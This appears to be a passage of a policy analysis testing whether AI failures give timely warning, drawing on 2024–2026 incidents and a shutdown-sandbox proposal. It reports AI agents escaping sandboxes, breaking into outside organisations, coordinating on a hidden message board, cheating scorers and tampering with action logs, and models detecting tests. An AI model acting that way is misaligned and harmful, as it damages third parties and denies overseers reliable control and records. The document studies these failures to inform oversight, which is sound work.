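Reasoning training improved many skills together, which is the kind of advance Barnett and Thiergart had in mind. Anthropic's original policy called for new tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that adjusts for better methods. A method equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute passes the fourfold mark in a single step, so the three-monthly tests might have been the only warning before the model was finished.

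The events of 2025 support the critique only in part. Developers still had some buffer, because o1 gave them at least a few months to see where the new method was heading, and Anthropic and OpenAI had safeguards ready when they released the models that worried them. But their tests did not give a clear early warning followed by a quiet period to prepare. By the time the companies acted, they couldn't tell whether their models had already reached the dangerous level. They treated that doubt as a reason to act, which is a sensible rule for a developer with no buffer left.

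Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough tests of a finished model could still catch capabilities that people might misuse before the model is released. They think testing then would be too late for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because it could do damage during training or when the company first uses it internally.

### When models outgrow the tests

If a model can do most of the tasks in a test suite, evaluators can't tell how much more it could do. METR's suite reached this point in 2026. METR had added longer tasks in January, when the best published time horizon was about five hours. About four months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement. That increase is about 1.7 doublings, which would have taken a year at the old rate and seven months at a doubling time of four months.

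METR can write longer tasks, but it has to know how long they take people. A task that takes a skilled programmer a month requires at least a month of paid work, and more if METR wants several people to try it. As horizons lengthen, each new set of tasks therefore takes longer to prepare and, if the trend is steadily exponential, stays useful for no longer than the previous set. METR found one way around this in the autumn of 2026, when it studied Anthropic's internal records and could look for signs of faster progress that no fixed set of tasks would show, but few evaluators have that kind of access.

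Some models have also become harder to test reliably. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes the February 2026 edition's finding that they can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. But evaluators can sometimes see what a reasoning model is doing from its written chain of reasoning. In their October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues call this a possible aid to monitoring but cite research in which the written steps did not match how the model had reached its answer.

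### Planning for a steep trend

Institutions can start work before each new model arrives. If horizons double every four months and continue to do so, a legislator can estimate today what models will do in two years and write the law for those models. Shah and colleagues recommend that developers plan this way, by forecasting when a model will reach a dangerous level and preparing safeguards by then. Institutions can plan like this for a steep trend they know about, but not for a jump they don't expect.

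Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, draw a similar lesson for universities and journals. "Institutions change over years, while models improve over months", they write, so a policy designed around today's models will take effect after newer ones have replaced them. They advise institutions to plan for continued increases in capability and to decide in advance how to respond when particular capabilities arrive.

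The record since o1-preview gives this advice some support. The companies that had written down their responses in 2023 acted within a year. A rule triggered by a capability also takes effect sooner when models improve faster, whereas the EU's date of 2 August 2026 did not depend on what OpenAI released. But such a trigger needs a reliable test, and in early 2026 models exceeded the range of the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. Forecasts can fail too. One based on the slower trend for non-reasoning models would have been wrong within a year of o1-preview.

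Kapoor and Narayanan would put less weight on tracking models, because the resilience measures they favour help regardless of which model comes next or when. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders some time. They also say that both sides of the debate support requirements for transparency, independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these. The federal government's delay on those measures had little to do with how fast the models were improving.

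## What each reading predicts about failures, and what failures occurred

Gradual feedback works only if people can learn from mild failures before serious ones arrive. For any one kind of failure, that requires:

time to notice + time to explain + time to correct < time from the first mild case to the first serious one

### Predictions about failures

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will see a system fail in minor work, and the developer will have time to fix it before anyone trusts a similar system with more important work. The two expect market forces to help, because AI that people can't control properly makes too many mistakes to be worth buying.

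In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted what would happen with systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise a single score over a long task. They accepted that this method is notorious for producing misbehaviour, and gave the example of a program that learned to circle endlessly in a boat-racing game, collecting points instead of finishing the race. But they thought that in open-ended real situations such agents would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous".

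If AI capabilities jump faster than people can learn from failures, the time between mild and serious failures should shrink with each generation of models. Some serious failures might have no mild predecessor. Serious failures might also happen out of public view if capability builds up inside AI companies, as Cotra feared.

The inequality can fail even if capability grows smoothly. People may notice a small failure early but correct it too slowly, perhaps because those who saw it can't stop the project, or because the fix covers one product and not the next. From outside, this looks much like a jump, because in both cases a serious failure happens before the defences are ready. Telling the two apart requires finding out whether anyone had a usable warning.

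### The record from 2024 to 2026

These are the main cases in which a model went beyond its assigned task. The delay runs from the first known event until the developer or the victim disclosed it.

| When | What happened | Known harm | Who found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview got round a broken hacking exercise | None | OpenAI | None, reported at release |
| Spring 2025 | o3 cheated in some of METR's tests | None | METR | None, reported at release |
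| From April 2026 | Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | Stolen credentials and several hundred database rows | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| June 2026 | An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Access to non-public files | OpenAI | About 3 months |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Stolen credentials and some private data | Hugging Face | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
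| Disclosed October 2026 | Several developers' agents entered Indian organisations' systems | Access to personal and confidential data | The developers | Unknown |

The later cases resemble the o1 case, though it looks trivial. OpenAI's system card for o1, a safety report published at release, describes a hacking exercise in which the practice target failed to start. o1-preview looked for the cause, found a mistake in the test's set-up and used it to get the answer directly. OpenAI called this benign but noted that the model had responded to an impossible task by gaining extra access.

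METR found such behaviour more often in o3. The model tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks where it could see how METR calculated the score, and in under 1% of its runs on a broader set of tasks.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case of deliberate misuse. A group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It had noticed the campaign in mid-September, banned the accounts and notified the victims it could identify. The product was already on the market, but the group used it for a high-stakes purpose.

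The first known break-ins by models that nobody had told to attack a real target happened in April 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were in hacking exercises run with Irregular, a testing company. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one.

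The Hugging Face attack began in training. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service on 12 May, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. On 26 May an agent got onto the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw examples of both behaviours in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the service by 8 July and resumed testing. That day, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. By 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

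Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that the company suspected an AI agent but did not learn whose it was until the following week. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, and it disclosed its part on 21 July. Outside investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

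The agents gained nothing from it. Most had already got the correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they got them. So Narayanan and Kapoor were right that such agents would be ineffective, but these agents were also dangerous.

More cases came out over the following months. After the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its AI had gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. In September, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported that no patient records had turned up among the files the agent reached. The portal was one of four Australian government websites that OpenAI's agents had entered, and OpenAI apologised, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed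 Personal and Confidential Data*. In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that several unnamed developers had admitted to similar break-ins in India.

Criminals were using agents too. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a September campaign against print-management software that compromised at least 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one American high school, the attacker had administrator control of the network seven minutes after getting in. That month, Spain's data protection agency was also investigating a report of a data breach allegedly involving an AI agent. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) presents it as the first such report to the agency. In December, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies*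 (2026), the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous attacker, while related attacks obtained cloud credentials from two other companies.

### Evidence that the warnings worked

The clearest example of gradual feedback is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model that could work on one problem for a very long time. OpenAI had told it to post its benchmark results only to an internal chat channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then submitted the results publicly.

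OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, and then restored limited access. Narayanan and Kapoor say a faulty system should be handled this way, although only OpenAI judged whether the repair had worked. Apart from the unwanted public submission, OpenAI describes no harm to anyone outside the company.

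Another company also learned from the Hugging Face attack within days. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day and found its three incidents by the next. It notified Irregular and the victims it could reach on 27 July, and published an account on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, Anthropic also halted some training temporarily, tightened security and reorganised.

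OpenAI responded by withdrawing the model behind most of the attack and pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the attack as one reason for moving more slowly, along with early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

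In September OpenAI went further and paused nearly all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. If the report is accurate, the kind of fault that had caused the July attack led OpenAI to hold back a model it had strong commercial reasons to release.

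Newer models may also behave better. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest of Anthropic's three models stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three unrelated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Some observers attribute the failures more to careless testing than to AI itself. The security company Bitdefender argued that OpenAI's models had not escaped robust safeguards, because OpenAI had never isolated its tests properly. Anthropic likewise regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a model with the wrong aims. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the weaknesses in the Indian cases were familiar ones, such as passwords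 and keys left exposed in code. If carelessness caused the failures, ordinary precautions can prevent many of them, which would favour the normal-technology view.

But Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that "What OpenAI was doing here was totally normal" and that people had tested models this way for years. In his view, the models had changed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their sandbox by combining previously unknown flaws. A sandbox that is safe for one model may be unsafe for the next, and its owner may not find out until a model escapes.

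### Lessons that stayed in one place

The model that escaped to submit its benchmark results had shown OpenAI that a persistent model would look for holes in a sandbox. OpenAI restored access to that model several weeks before 20 July, so the new monitoring was probably running before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was also monitoring many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the hacking evaluations in which the attack began. OpenAI later calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

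By OpenAI's timeline, an agent first accessed the internet without authorisation 46 days before the break-in. Somebody noticed within days, early enough for OpenAI to act, but the warning did not reach people who understood what it meant. A jump in capability therefore can't fully explain the break-in. This pattern is expected if small failures are visible but corrected too slowly.

The underlying problem had already appeared in 2024, when o1-preview looked for another way to get the answer because its exercise was broken. During the 2026 Hugging Face attack, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In both cases, models that could not do a task as intended looked for more access. OpenAI said only after the attack that it was expanding its use of training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or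 impossible. It had published the o1-preview example 22 months earlier.

The Medicare case became public in September, but the access took place in June, before OpenAI had tightened its controls, so it isn't a repeated failure. The Indian cases might also predate those changes. An incident on 20 September is a better example of recurrence, because it came less than a month after OpenAI had described its stricter containment. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got round restrictions on internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. The containment had failed again, though OpenAI caught this quickly and the known harm was slight, which is an improvement on July.

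Victims were also slow to correct their own weaknesses. CERT-In found that companies that cleaned up incompletely after a criminal attack suffered a second, larger one. It also said that these campaigns now had an impact within hours instead of days. Companies therefore have much less time between the first sign of an intruder and serious damage, even if the intruder uses only familiar methods.

The harm clearly grew over time. A harmless shortcut in September 2024 was followed by frequent cheating by spring 2025, break-ins by April 2026 and a mass attack that July. The cases cluster partly because companies were searching harder by the summer of 2026 and one disclosure prompted the next. There are too few cases, of too many different kinds, to tell whether the time between mild and serious failures is shrinking.

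### Tests as a high-stakes use

Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during work very unlike the minor, closely watched tasks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect new systems to start with. Developers test a model's hacking ability before release, and they turn off many of its safeguards to find out the most it can do. A new model therefore does some of its riskiest work first, inside the company, when it is least restrained.

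Customers got safer versions of the models than the ones tested. OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it during such tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. This evidence supports the normal-technology view of public products, where developers have strong reasons to prevent trouble. It also means that people watching only public products would have had little warning of what was happening in the tests.

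If an agent can leave a test, the stakes depend on what it can reach from there, even though nothing inside the test is real. People would see Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary robot stealing paperclips from a shop, but nobody sees an agent's mistakes in a test unless somebody reads the logs. Nobody examined Anthropic's logs from April until July.

The failures were harder to catch because they were rare. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. If every run had carried the same risk, someone who checked 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding a break-in. But the risk was uneven, since four of the six runs came from a single exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real website. Testers who knew to look closely at that exercise might have found the problem quickly.

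Kapoor and Narayanan have accepted that attackers don't wait for adoption, but the defences they recommend did help in some cases. Hugging Face spotted its intruder, Perplexity blocked its attacker, and a firewall stopped at least one attempt in the September campaign. Hugging Face had to use Chinese models in its defence because OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models would not help with such work. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools, although Platformer regards the alliance mostly as lobbying. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly cite the episode as a drawback of restricting powerful models.

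### Failures that nobody reports

None of the Indian organisations detected the agents in their systems, and neither did the two victims Anthropic was able to reach. They found out from AI companies, which in India told them voluntarily. European law requires organisations to report many breaches of personal data, but they can only report breaches they know about.

The known cases are only some of the failures, and nobody knows what share. If victims noticed one break-in in five and developers independently found half of all break-ins, 40% would never come to light. The true figures could be much better or worse. CERT-In saw agents find and use the same exposed credential again in separate operations, which suggests that an unnoticed failure can keep repeating.

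The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that databases of AI incidents are also skewed because they draw on news reports, which cover what journalists find newsworthy. The essay calls for more research into how attackers use AI and for rules requiring that harmful events be reported. Such rules would help with agents that belong to known companies, but would do little about an attacker who runs a freely available model on a private computer.

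Outsiders have also seen little of the evidence on the cases that became public. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the only outside examination of the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face attack. (Cotra was by then working at METR.) The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and covered only 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the first warnings, in May, and the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI redacted parts of the published account, but the investigators say that, except where they note it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

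Some of the agents had also tampered with records of their actions to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But human investigators rely on the same records, so if agents learned to do this well, a serious failure could look like an uneventful test.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask which training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted the law to guarantee investigators access after severe incidents, as in American air-crash investigations. Air-crash investigators can usually finish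 before a new generation of aircraft is in service, whereas an AI company may have trained a stronger model by the time the report is ready.

### When a mild failure is a fair warning

Even a complete list of past failures would be weak evidence about a model that is far more capable than its predecessors. If there had been ten incidents and none was catastrophic, the chance that the next one will be could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit assumes that the next incident will involve the same sort of system as the last ten, so the calculation gives no limit after a jump in capability.

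*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes what would make early failures a dependable warning. The paper explores giving an AI the primary goal of being switched off. Developers would put the AI in a weak inner sandbox with an off switch just outside, and put both inside a much stronger outer sandbox. An AI that was becoming dangerous would be able to leave the inner sandbox and would then switch itself off.

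Conitzer represents an AI by a list of its capabilities. For every dangerous list *c*, he assumes that there is a warning level *a*, lower in every capability, such that:

- (a) any AI at or above *a* can get out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) developers will at some point try an AI with capabilities *b*, where *a* < *b* < *c*, and will finish evaluating it before they try a more powerful one;
- (c) that AI will leave the inner sandbox and switch itself off at once;
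- (d) developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

Under these assumptions, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, because developers would try *b* before reaching *c*, see it switch itself off, and stop. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and says he lists them mainly to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof.

Assumptions (b) and (d) matter for any plan to learn from early failures, whether or not the AI wants to be switched off. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at level 8 and starts causing visible failures at level 5. A company whose models reach levels 4, 6 and 8 in turn gets a warning from the level 6 model, but a company that goes straight from 4 to 9 gets none. This is why Conitzer says that (b) rules out large sudden jumps. Even without a jump, a company can miss the warning if it starts using the level 8 model before it has understood what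 the level 6 model did.

OpenAI came close to making that mistake. Its intermediate models failed in informative ways, but during May and June it was training several new research models when no one had yet recognised the importance of the first signs of trouble. It also found that evaluating a model can do harm, so the intermediate model has to be weak enough for developers to test safely.

The pauses fell short of (d). OpenAI stopped some work for weeks, resumed it under stricter controls and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Conitzer thinks restarting could be reasonable if developers first study what happened and learn enough to be comfortable continuing. He worries that they will instead keep strengthening the sandbox so the AI can keep working, taking a bigger risk each time. The escape on 20 September suggests that OpenAI had not yet learned enough from what happened in July, though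 it responded with a broader pause than before.

This kind of warning could fail in a jump like that of 2024 if the distance between *a* and *c* is too small. That distance is the safety buffer that Barnett and Thiergart thought might be too small. For hacking, the cases of 2026 give a rough idea of where visible failures begin. Nobody has located either level for biological weapons, or for an AI that hides its failures from its developer.
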